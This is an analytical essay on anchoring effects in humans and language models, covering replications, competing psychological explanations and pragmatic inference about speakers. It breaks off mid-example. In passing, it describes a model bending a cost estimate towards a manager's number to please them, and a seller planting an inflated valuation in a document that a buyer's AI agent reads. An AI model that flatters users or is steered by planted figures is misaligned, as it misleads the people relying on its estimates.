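# Anchoring in language models: reasoning error or cooperative inference about the speaker

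## What anchoring is and what has to be decided

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to be closer to a number mentioned beforehand than it otherwise would be. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. They showed their subjects a spinning wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each subject first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

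Language models show a similar effect. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, asked six small open models the wheel question. The models were also asked variants about Asian, South American or French-speaking countries, because their training data may have described the original experiment. On the variants, a higher number mostly produced a higher estimate, though the size of the shift varied considerably between models.

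The number on the wheel is the anchor. The comparative question asks whether the true value is above or below it, and most experiments still present anchors this way. A shift toward the wheel's number seems like a bias, because that number has nothing to do with the United Nations. But most numbers that people put into a question are not arbitrary, and a listener who ignored them all would often give less accurate estimates. So anyone who sees a model's estimate shift has to decide whether the shift was a mistake or a sensible reading of what the speaker meant.

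### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the pull comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. It divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

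Jacowitz and Kahneman had a separate calibration group estimate each quantity with no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as anchors. The anchors were therefore low or high, but still numbers that some people would have offered unprompted. For the length of the Mississippi, the calibration group's median was 800 miles. People who first compared the river with 70 miles gave a median of 300, and people who first compared it with 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. The anchoring index is the difference between those two medians divided by the difference between the anchors, which here is 1,200/1,930, or 0.62.

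The river is more than 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor improved the typical estimate and the low anchor made it worse. The single index of 0.62 covers both effects because it measures how far people moved, not whether they should have.

### How well the effect holds up in people

Few findings in psychology have replicated as well as anchoring. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the first report of the "Many Labs" project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested thirteen classic effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. They took four anchoring questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Each question produced a significant effect in the expected direction in all 36 samples. Psychologists conventionally call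 a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, and the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ranged from 1.17 for the distance to 2.42 for the births.

The Many Labs replication replaced the original study's comparative question with a statement of fact, for instance that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants or fewer than 5 million. This matters because a true bound rules out every answer on the wrong side of it, and a reader may reasonably assume that whoever supplied it chose one close enough to the answer to be useful. The replication leaves no doubt that anchors influence estimates, but it cannot show that this influence is irrational.

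The same problem appears in larger collections of data. In *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) pooled 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people from 96 studies, and found no difference in effect size between published and unpublished work. They also recorded where each anchor came from. Some were openly random, such as the last digits of a participant's phone number, some came with no explanation, and some had a bearing on the answer, such as another participant's estimate. Experiments that are all called anchoring therefore put people in quite different positions.

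Whether an anchor is random seems to matter. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, analysed 2,601 effect sizes and found an average of 0.825 standard deviations, which was still large after they allowed for publication bias. But they found evidence of smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number. Across 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell goods, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) found a moderate effect that was weaker than early studies had reported and stronger for anchors that were not random. Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) set the anchor price for a bottle of wine by rolling two dice and found no anchoring.

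The evidence for anchoring in humans is overwhelming for anchors in general but considerably less reliable for anchors that people know to be meaningless. This is awkward for the standard account of anchoring as plain irrationality, because its main example is the wheel of fortune, which produces a number that people believe is random.

### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can produce an answer such as "45 per cent" this way without necessarily looking up or calculating the figure in a separate step. Every token in the prompt, including those in an anchor, can affect the probabilities.

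Valencia-Clavijo used this fact to obtain an estimate without having the model write one. The study scored each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100% as a continuation of the prompt, rescaled the scores to sum to one, and took the probability-weighted average. An anchor may shift that average without changing the most likely answer, so a test based only on written answers can miss part of the anchor's effect.

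Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text, from a very large body of it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses, and training on human preferences, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. Either stage could plausibly cause anchoring. The base model has processed many passages in which a figure given in a question was close to the answer. Post-training also rewards responses people like, and people may like responses that repeat their own numbers.

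Many assistants also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. This reasoning becomes part of the text the model continues, so it may correct for an anchor, or it may repeat the anchor and build on it.

### When a shift is an error

A shift is an error if the number carried no information about the answer, or if the estimate moved further than the information warranted. It is a sound inference if a well-informed listener would have moved as far, meaning a listener who starts with the same knowledge of the subject as the judge and also understands how the number came to be mentioned.

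By this standard an index of 1 can be right. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests whether models' forecasts lean towards good or bad outcomes. When a scenario gave no base rate and the models had to infer a probability, all 16 models in the main test showed a lean, fourteen towards optimism and two towards pessimism. When the scenario stated the relevant base rate, all of the models reported it, with an average deviation of 0.00, so complete dependence on a number in the prompt removed the distortion.

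An index of 0 can be right too, even when the number isn't random. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) gives models the same numbers, all off by a factor of 1.5, and labels them either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. The paper notes that a model which knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore the numbers whatever their label. For example, someone who knows the height of Everest has no reason to change their answer because a reference book misprints it.

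So the less a judge knows, the more an informative number should move it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence stay susceptible even when they are accurate. The paper treats this as a failure of robustness, which is fair for random anchors. But when an anchor might be informative, a sensible listener who is unsure will move towards it, and the confidently wrong model's fault is its confidence.

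In the hard cases in between, the number deserves some weight and the dispute is over how much. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) ran an experiment in a mobile game where players predict real events, such as how long a flight from Toronto to Paris will take. Some players could see the longest flight time of the previous ten days and others the shortest. All of these hints were true. The mean anchoring index was 0.61, higher than the 0.49 that Jacowitz and Kahneman had found, and Yasseri and Reher describe the result as irrational reliance on the information given.

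That verdict goes beyond the evidence. Recent flight times bear on the next flight, so the players had good reason to use them. They may well have used them too much, since a hint labelled as the longest time in ten days is not a typical one. But to show this, one would need to know how far the hint should have moved them, which can't be worked out from the index alone. Yasseri and Reher acknowledge that proof of anchoring is strongest when the number is uninformative, and that their game needed relevant hints to keep people playing.

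### Evidence, request or noise

Part of the difficulty is that a number can appear in a prompt for different reasons. It may be evidence, as when a user mentions last year's figure. It may be a request, as when a manager asks for a cost estimate and adds that it should be around two million. Or it may be noise, left over from another part of the document and unrelated to the question.

Anchoring is most clearly an error when the anchor is random noise. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on a fixed shoplifting case, preceded by one sentence giving the total of two dice. Changing the total changed the average prison sentence implied by the model's answers. A dice total is irrelevant to a thief's punishment, whatever the speaker meant by mentioning it. General weakness at reasoning doesn't explain the result either, since Jev chose the correct option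 in all 500 responses to each of nine questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer.

Requests are harder to classify. If the manager wants a budget drafted to a ceiling of two million, a model that writes one totalling two million has done the job and made no error of estimation. If the manager wants to know what the project will cost, a model that bends its figure towards two million to please them is being sycophantic, because it puts agreement ahead of accuracy. The manager may also know the business well enough for two million to be a decent guess, and a model that moves towards the number for that reason is treating it as evidence. All three cases would produce the same index.

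Even the stated source of a number can mislead people about its worth. In twelve further questions, Yasseri and Reher replaced the true hints with invented predictions attributed to a named member of the game's team, and these pulled players' estimates toward them more strongly than the facts had. The players were misled because the predictions were made up, but their inference was reasonable, since an insider's forecast bears more directly on the question than last week's high or low.

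### The rival explanations and what depends on them

Three explanations of anchoring dominate the literature, but Röseler and colleagues note that none is generally accepted. The first is insufficient adjustment, in which a person starts from the anchor, moves away from it and stops too soon. The second is selective accessibility, in which considering whether the anchor might be the answer brings to mind facts that fit it, which then shape the estimate. The third is pragmatic inference, in which a listener takes the number as informative because cooperative speakers mention relevant things.

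It matters in practice which explanation is true of language models. Suppose an estate agent asks a model what a house is worth and includes the owner's asking price. If a processing fault pulls the model's estimate towards that price, explaining that the owner is an optimist may do little good, and it is safer to leave the price out. If the model is inferring why the agent mentioned the price, saying where it came from should change how much weight the model gives it. Leaving the price out would then discard useful information, because asking prices are some evidence of value.

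People who test and train models face the same choice. A benchmark that scores every shift as bias will penalize a model for using good evidence, and a developer who trains a model to score well on it may end up with an assistant that disregards what its users know. Treating every shift as sensible is also risky, because a model that gives weight to any number with a plausible source can be manipulated by anyone able to plant one. For example, a seller could write an inflated valuation into a document that a buyer's software agent will read.

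## Two explanations that make anchoring a fault of processing

Psychologists have proposed two explanations of how anchoring could be a fault of processing. According to insufficient adjustment, people stop searching for an answer too soon. Selective accessibility places the error earlier, when the anchor skews the facts people are working from. Neither explanation requires people to believe that the anchor is informative, so both can account for anchoring on a number from a wheel of fortune.

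### Stopping at the near edge of what is plausible

*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) describes the steps that the adjustment account assumes. Suppose someone has to estimate the length of the Mississippi after comparing it with 1,200 miles. They decide that the river is longer and try a higher figure. If that still seems too low, they raise it and check again. They stop at the first figure that seems good enough.

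Someone who doesn't know the answer will find many figures good enough, say anything from 1,800 to 3,000 miles. If they adjust upward from an anchor of 1,200, they stop at about 1,800, and if they adjust downward from an anchor of 3,500, they stop at about 3,000. With the same knowledge, they can therefore give answers 1,200 miles apart, which is an anchoring index of 1,200/2,300, or 0.52. More generally, when the anchors lie on either side of the plausible range, the index is the width of that range divided by the gap between the anchors. The index shrinks as people learn more about the subject and reaches 0 for someone who knows the answer.

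The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found the clearest signs of this process with anchors people supply themselves. Someone asked when George Washington was elected president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forward because they know it is too early. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described their thinking mentioned adjusting only when they had supplied the anchor themselves. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) showed that people tend to adjust too little from such anchors, and *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) traced this to people stopping once they reached a plausible value.

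In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich also found that rewards for accuracy and warnings about the bias moved people further from self-generated anchors, but not from anchors that the experimenter had provided. If adjusting takes effort, people who try harder should adjust more. They therefore concluded that people do not adjust from provided anchors, and that selective accessibility explains the effect with those anchors.

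Part of this evidence has since weakened. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of attempts to repeat published studies, lists two for the 2006 paper, one that failed and one with mixed results. The failed attempt produced evidence against the claim that warning people changes how far they adjust from their own anchors.

### Why rewards for accuracy often fail

Simmons and colleagues had a simpler explanation for why rewards make no difference with provided anchors. They argued that people often don't know whether to adjust up or down. In their example, someone who estimates how many hairs a buffalo has after considering the figure 500,000 might guess 520,000 without much confidence that the answer is above 500,000. If offered money for accuracy, they have no particular reason to go higher and may well move back towards the anchor. The person who starts from 1776 doesn't have this problem,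 because they chose that year knowing that the answer was later.

To test the idea, Simmons and colleagues gave 249 students ten questions with anchors and an instruction meant to keep them from treating the anchors as informative. Some students learned whether each true answer was above or below the anchor, and some could win $100 for the most accurate estimates. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but had no reliable effect among the others.

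The average index was 0.32 when students knew the direction and 0.51 when they did not. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the first group had a true bound, like the participants in the Many Labs replication. But having a true bound does not explain why the prize helped only that group.

In another experiment, Simmons and colleagues kept the anchor the same and changed the question. Some people estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others estimated the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups tended to start from normal human temperature. When then offered a chance at a prize for accuracy, the first group moved their estimates further from that starting point, while the bobcat group moved theirs back towards it.

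These results suggest that people adjust from anchors they are given, not only from ones they generate themselves, and that extra effort moves them further from the anchor only when they are sure which direction to adjust. The bobcat group's move back toward the anchor was not necessarily a mistake, because human body temperature is decent evidence about another mammal's.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) attributes part of the shortfall to a reluctance to make adjustments that seem extreme. In most of its seven studies (5,279 participants in total), people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment allowed. This part of the shortfall is harder to defend, because the limit had no bearing on the true answer and should not have affected where people stopped.

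### Stopping early as a good use of limited time

Insufficient adjustment can be sensible, because thinking takes time that could be used for other things. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Quentin Huys argued that someone with limited time should stop adjusting before reaching the best answer they are capable of. Each step improves the estimate, but later steps improve it less and take just as long. It makes sense to stop when the next step would improve the estimate too little to justify the time.

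A simplified example shows how this leaves a bias. Suppose the anchor is 100 units away from the estimate a person would reach with unlimited time. Each step halves the remaining distance. The person loses 5 points for each step and 1 point for each unit of error in the final answer. Four steps reduce the error to 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 units. A fifth would save about 3 points but use up 5, so the person should stop, with an estimate still 6.25 units too close to the anchor. If each step used up 10 points, they should stop after three steps, with an error of 12.5 units. If the penalty for error then doubled, the fourth step would be worth taking again.

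People who reason this way will adjust less when delay is heavily penalized and more when errors are. Lieder and colleagues reported both effects in experiments, for both provided and self-generated anchors. They also showed that a mathematical model based on the argument accounts for ten known features of anchoring, including the puzzling results with rewards.

According to this argument, the person who made the estimate may have had no better way to use the time available. But if the anchor was random, the estimate is still closer to it than the evidence warrants, and someone relying on the estimate will be misled.

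Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, object that the task in those experiments was very different from ordinary anchoring, and they tested the role of time more directly. Their version of the adjustment account treats an estimate as the result of a series of jumps away from the anchor, with a pause between jumps. A person who has to answer early makes fewer jumps and so should end up closer to the anchor. In four studies with preregistered hypotheses and 898 participants, time pressure had no detectable effect on the strength of anchoring (pooled correlation 0.02).

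Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current model, though they still see promise in a version where people can move back towards the anchor as well as away from it. That conclusion is a little strong for the evidence. Two of the four studies used new ways of answering that did not reproduce the usual anchoring effect, so they provide little evidence about whether time pressure would increase it.

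The other two studies, with 548 participants in total, did produce strong anchoring. In one, a seven-second limit cut the average answering time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2 but left the anchoring effect about the same size. That is a problem for any account in which people move steadily away from the anchor, including Lieder and colleagues' account, unless people adjust faster when they are in a hurry.

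### The facts that come to mind

Adjustment also does not easily explain why plausible anchors affect estimates. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an experiment in which people estimated the price of a house after seeing a figure between $65,900 and $83,900. The actual listing price was $74,900. All the figures were believable, so people did not need to adjust away from them to reach an acceptable answer, yet their estimates still followed the anchors.

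Their alternative is selective accessibility, which begins with the comparative question. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people consider whether it might be 3,000 miles long and look for facts that fit. They may picture the river running from the northern border of the United States to the southern one. If the anchor is 200 miles, they need only think of the stretch in Louisiana. When they then estimate the length, the facts they have just used are the easiest to recall, and those facts are one-sided even if they are all true.

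A simpler possibility is that the number stays in mind and influences whatever figure comes next. Strack and Mussweiler tested this by having students compare the height or width of a building with a high or low number, which the students understood to be random. For the Brandenburg Gate, the anchors were 150 and 25 metres. Students who then estimated the same dimension gave averages of 82.5 metres after the high anchor and 30 after the low one. Students who estimated the other dimension gave averages of 45 and 32.3.

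If the number alone were responsible, switching dimensions should have made little difference. Selective accessibility explains the drop, because facts about something's height are little help in judging its width. But the experiment had only 32 participants, split across two buildings and four conditions. The result also fits the view that people treat anchors as hints, since a hint about height would be little help with width either.

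Response times gave further support. In another experiment, 67 students took longer to answer the comparative question when the anchor was plausible than when it was absurd, but then gave their own estimate faster, as expected if a plausible anchor makes people gather facts they can reuse for the estimate.

An absurd anchor calls for less thought. Anyone who knows only that the Elbe is a river in Germany can tell that it is shorter than 45,000 kilometres. Yet absurd anchors influenced estimates at least as much as plausible ones. Strack and Mussweiler use this as evidence against the idea that anchoring is purely a matter of conversation, because nobody could take 45,000 kilometres as a helpful hint.

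The result is also hard for them to explain, since people who reject an anchor at once have gathered few facts that could bias them. Strack and Mussweiler allow that in such cases people may adjust to the edge of the plausible range and then test whether that value could be right. So the two explanations can both be true. Simmons and colleagues point out that a person can recall facts that fit the anchor and also adjust away from it.

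### Arguing against the anchor

If anchoring comes from one-sided recall, recalling facts from the other side should reduce it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried this technique, called considering the opposite, on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter posing as a customer brought in a ten-year-old Opel. He told some experts he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others 5,000, then asked each for a valuation. Half of the experts first had to give arguments against the customer's figure.

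| | Average after 2,800 marks | Average after 5,000 marks | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 0.47 |
| Arguments against the anchor | 2,783 | 3,130 | 0.16 |

The index here uses averages rather than medians. The improvement is large but may have more than one cause. Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether experts were reluctant to insult a customer by naming a much lower price until the customer invited criticism. They replied that the technique also raised valuations after the low anchor, where politeness was not an obstacle.

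Another problem is that the experimenter introduced the request by mentioning a friend who thought the price too high or too low. An expert could reasonably give this second opinion some weight, so the gap may have narrowed partly because of the friend's view and not only because the experts searched their memories.

A follow-up experiment avoided this problem. Thirty-one students estimated the probabilities of two political events, one of them Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election. They first compared each probability with 20 or 80 per cent, and the instructions emphasised that these figures were random. Some students then listed three reasons why the event would happen, and others listed three reasons why it would not. The reasons moved estimates in the expected direction but did not significantly change the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups.

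So considering the opposite seems to push estimates in the other direction without removing the anchor's influence. The push can be too strong. Students who argued against the high anchor gave lower estimates on average than students who argued against the low one, which reverses the usual effect. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the technique can distort an accurate judgement. This is a particular risk when the anchor is informative. A mechanic who hears a fair price from a knowledgeable owner and then lists only reasons against it will probably give a worse valuation.

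Teaching people about biases in general has had mixed results. One of the more encouraging results comes from Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*. They asked developers a question that mentioned either 1 or 200 lines of code, then asked how many lines per hour they had written on their last project. The anchors shifted estimates by 1.19 standard deviations overall, but by only 0.72 among developers who had just attended a workshop on cognitive biases.

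Nearly all of the change was in the high-anchor group, where the median was 30 lines among developers who had attended and 100 among those who had not. The low-anchor median was 10 in both cases. However, the developers who attended came from a separate series of experiments, so differences between companies may explain part of the result.

### Failed replications of selective accessibility

Some of the most direct evidence for selective accessibility came from a word-recognition test in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). People compared the average price of a German car with a high or low figure, then had to recognise words as quickly as possible. They recognised words linked to expensive cars faster after the high figure, and words linked to cheap cars faster after the low one. This seemed to show that the anchor changed which facts were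 easiest to recall, even before anyone had given an estimate.

Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate this finding in four experiments with this kind of test, reported in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. A fifth experiment used a different method and also found no evidence for selective accessibility.

Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, tested this more directly by having people name an example from the relevant category after the comparison. If selective accessibility were right, a high anchor for car prices should make people think of expensive cars, but the anchors did not have this effect. Bahník and Strack (2016) had earlier published evidence for the theory in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. They argued that a comparison should have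 no additional influence if the estimate itself already brings the same facts to mind, and they reported results that fit this prediction.

Röseler and colleagues now describe selective accessibility as falsified. The failed replications remove much of the reason for believing it, but they are less conclusive as a refutation, because a change in what people recall could be large enough to shift an estimate and still be too small to show up in reaction times or in a single example. Harris and colleagues themselves consider the theoretical basis of some earlier tests shaky, which makes a failure on those tests harder to interpret. The theory still has defenders, and the conference paper *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that both processes contribute.

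### What adjustment would be in a language model

A written chain of thought is the closest thing to adjustment in a language model. If a prompt mentions 1,200 miles, a model might write that the Mississippi must be longer, try 1,800, write that this seems reasonable and give it as the answer. These steps would match the account of how people adjust, including the early stop.

The comparison is weaker when the model answers immediately. It then performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so it has no loop of trying and checking that could stop too early. Something like adjustment might still happen within those operations, but an anchored answer would not be evidence of it.

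Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may not show how it arrived at the number. A model can write a series of steps leading to an answer that was already the most likely one before it wrote any of them. The reasoning also doesn't have to start from the anchor. If a model recalls the river's length from its training, or adds up the lengths of several stretches, it isn't adjusting from the anchor.

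The argument about limited time applies mostly to the people who build and use the model. A model doesn't get tired, and the length of its reasoning depends on its training and on limits set by its developers or users. They pay for every token, so they may reasonably accept a small bias in return for a shorter answer. That tradeoff makes sense only if longer reasoning would reduce the bias, and it may not.

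### What accessibility would be in a language model

Selective accessibility seems to fit language models more naturally. A question that mentions 3,000 miles may make the model more likely to write sentences about very long rivers, and those it writes before answering can influence its estimate.

But the human theory specifically describes a person who tests a possibility, recalls facts that fit, and later bases an estimate on those facts. A model that answers immediately may have no separate stage of recall. The anchor could raise the probability of similar digits without the model using any facts about rivers. That would be much closer to the effect Strack and Mussweiler designed their Brandenburg Gate experiment to rule out, in which the number alone shifts the estimate.

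The context could therefore make an answer near the anchor more likely because the model copied digits, because it produced a one-sided set of facts, or because it had learned from its training text that figures in questions are often close to the answer. The last may be a sound inference. To support selective accessibility in particular, a study would have to show more than a shift toward the anchor. It would have to show that the anchor changes the facts a model draws on and that those facts then change its estimate.

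Considering the opposite is easy to try on a language model, because a prompt can tell the model to list reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Listing them may then move the estimate away from the anchor. If models respond as the students did when estimating Kohl's chances, this would happen whether or not the anchor was misleading, and a model that argued against a figure from a reliable source could give a less accurate estimate.

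## The explanation that makes anchoring an inference about the speaker

Insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility explain anchoring by what people do with a number once they have it, while pragmatic inference explains it by what they infer from someone's choice to mention it. A person who asks whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles may have had a reason for choosing that figure. A listener who allows for this will give an estimate closer to 1,200 than they otherwise would. If the speaker did have a good reason, the estimate will usually be more accurate.

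### Grice's cooperative principle

The philosopher Paul Grice developed the theory behind this explanation in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that people in a conversation usually share a purpose, and that each expects the other to say what this purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and listed more specific maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the other person needs, and no more. They should not say things they believe are false or have too little evidence for. They should also be clear and relevant, and the maxim of relevance matters most for anchoring.

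In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can conclude that the garage is probably open, even though the passer-by hasn't said so, because the reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by knew it was closed. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature. The listener reaches it by working out what the speaker must believe for the remark to be cooperative.

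A comparative question invites similar reasoning. Asking whether a river is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles would be odd if the answer were obvious, so a listener may conclude that the true length isn't very far from 1,200.

Speakers can also cancel an implicature. In the garage example, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, the speaker can add that he doesn't know whether the garage is open, and the listener then has no grounds for assuming that it is. Telling people that a number came from a wheel of fortune should work the same way. If they believe it, they have no reason to treat the number as a hint, and their estimates should stop moving toward it.

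Grice admitted that he found questions about relevance exceedingly difficult, and some critics have complained that his maxims are too loosely worked out to explain many implicatures. This is a serious gap for anchoring. A listener can infer from the maxim of relevance that the river's length is somewhere near 1,200 miles, but not how near, so the maxim can't show whether the listener has moved their estimate too far toward that number.

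### What subjects assume about the experimenter

In *Judgement in a Social Context* (1993), the psychologist Norbert Schwarz used Grice's theory to criticise research on bias. He pointed out that researchers follow the maxims in ordinary conversation but often break them in experiments, where they give subjects irrelevant information in a setting that suggests it is relevant. Subjects have no reason to suspect that it is irrelevant, and they usually can't find out by asking, because an experimenter following a script will just repeat the instructions. So they try to work out why the information is there, as they would in any other conversation.

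Schwarz and three colleagues tested this by adapting a well-known experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Subjects read about a man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, then judged how likely he was to be an engineer. In the original experiment, subjects gave much the same answer whether engineers made up 30 or 70 per cent of his group, so they seemed to be ignoring an important fact. Schwarz's team used the 30 per cent version. Subjects who thought a psychologist had written the description put the probability at 0.76 on average. Others were told that a computer had picked the same sentences at random from a file about the man, and their average was 0.40.

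The subjects were right to respond to this difference, because a psychologist would presumably choose the most informative details and a random draw would not. Their apparent neglect of the 30 per cent was therefore partly a judgement about who had chosen the description.

Another of Schwarz's examples is closer to anchoring. Researchers asked German adults how much television they watched each day and gave them a list of possible answers. When the lowest option was "up to 2½ hours", 37.5 per cent reported watching more than that, compared with only 16.2 per cent when "more than 2½ hours" was the highest option. Schwarz argues that people took the middle of the list as typical because they assumed the researchers knew roughly how much people watch. In unpublished data, the effect disappeared when students learned that the list came from a survey of the elderly.

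Knowing that a question was chosen at random can also remove its effect. In one experiment, people who heard someone being asked what she would do to liven up a party inferred that she was outgoing, but not if they knew the questions had been drawn from a fishbowl. The pragmatic account predicts that a number from a wheel of fortune should likewise have no effect, which makes the original anchoring result more surprising.

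The instructions in that experiment may be part of the reason. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, quote Tversky and Kahneman's description, in which subjects had to reach their estimate "by moving upward or downward from the given number". An experimenter who tells people to start from a number gives them some reason to think it is a sensible place to start.

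Schwarz thought most biases had several causes, and that experiments exaggerate them by breaking conversational rules that subjects expect researchers to follow. He did not claim that conversation explains every bias.

### Why precise numbers pull harder

Listeners can also infer how much a speaker knows from how precisely the speaker states a number. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told only that it is somewhere in the south. He concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town, since a cooperative person who knew would have named it. By the same reasoning, a person who gives an exact figure probably has good grounds for it.

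Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that people consider an estimate more precise and have more confidence in it when the speaker uses finer units. The units made no difference when the speaker seemed untrustworthy or ignorant of the subject.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, then tested whether this applies to anchors. They asked 112 people to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive that customers buy for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a retailer, estimates averaged $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. Other participants saw a computer program appear to calculate the price as the average at three shops. Their estimates averaged $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, which is no real difference.

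An earlier explanation was that precise numbers make people think in smaller units, so they adjust in smaller steps. If so, the effect should not depend on who supplied the number. The result with the computer suggests that it does, but the evidence is modest because each condition had fewer than 30 people and the statistical test only just reached the usual threshold.

The computer's price was no less accurate than the retailer's, but nobody had decided to include the cents in it, so they were not a sign of how much anyone knew. The round price had about the same influence from either source, as it should, because a correct price is evidence about costs wherever it comes from.

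Precision also affected estimates only where it was relevant. Zhang and Schwarz told participants, mostly undergraduates, that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting made either 50 or 50.2 per cent of his shots. The precise figure raised the average estimate for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0 to 47.3 per cent. It made no reliable difference to estimates for the player ranked 108th, where a few tenths of a point hardly matter.

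In a follow-up, people who heard either figure put the 108th player at about 33 per cent, while those who heard neither put him at 42. Hearing a figure had lowered their estimates, moving them away from it. The lower estimates were a reasonable inference, since a player about a hundred places below someone who makes half his shots must be considerably worse. A simple pull towards the number can't explain the result, but selective accessibility might, because Strack and Mussweiler also found estimates moving away from an anchor when the comparison and the estimate were about sufficiently different things.

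### Listeners who reason about speakers

The Rational Speech Act framework turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. It is Bayesian, which means that listeners start with beliefs about the world and revise them according to how likely the words they heard would be if each possibility were true. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers:

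- A literal listener rules out every possibility that would make the words false, and keeps the rest in proportion to how likely they were beforehand.
- A speaker tends to choose words that would lead the literal listener to the truth, with some allowance for the effort of saying them.
- A pragmatic listener multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability that the speaker would have chosen those words if it were true.

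In symbols, for a possible state of the world s and an utterance u, the speaker and the pragmatic listener follow these rules, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

speaker: P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log P_literal(s | u) − cost of u])

pragmatic listener: P(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P_speaker(u | s)

The number α sets how reliably the speaker chooses the most useful words.

Suppose a speaker and listener can see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker must pick out one of them with a single word, and she says "blue". A literal listener would think the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which would have identified it. With α set to 1 and all words equally easy to say, she would say "blue" a third of the time for the circle and half of the time for the blue square. A pragmatic listener who thought all three objects equally likely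 beforehand therefore gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 60 per cent.

A listener with good reason to expect the circle could still conclude that she meant the circle, because listeners weigh a speaker's words against what they already believe. An anchor should likewise have less influence on a listener who knows the subject well.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's rule combines truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The basic version has no separate component for relevance and assumes everyone already knows what the conversation is about. Later versions allow for uncertainty about which question the speaker is addressing, what the speaker knows, or, as in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), whether the speaker is biased.

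*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) applies this approach to numerical expressions such as "around 20". In its model, the speaker has observed the quantity only imperfectly, and the listener infers both what the speaker observed and what the quantity is likely to be. In anchoring, the number may also have come from a source with no information about the quantity.

### How far a number should move a listener

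Suppose someone is estimating how many people attended a lecture. Their best guess is 100, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so they think there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 80 and 120. They then hear a number that could have come from either of two sources:

- An informed speaker gives the true attendance plus an error, which also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 and is as likely to be too high as too low.
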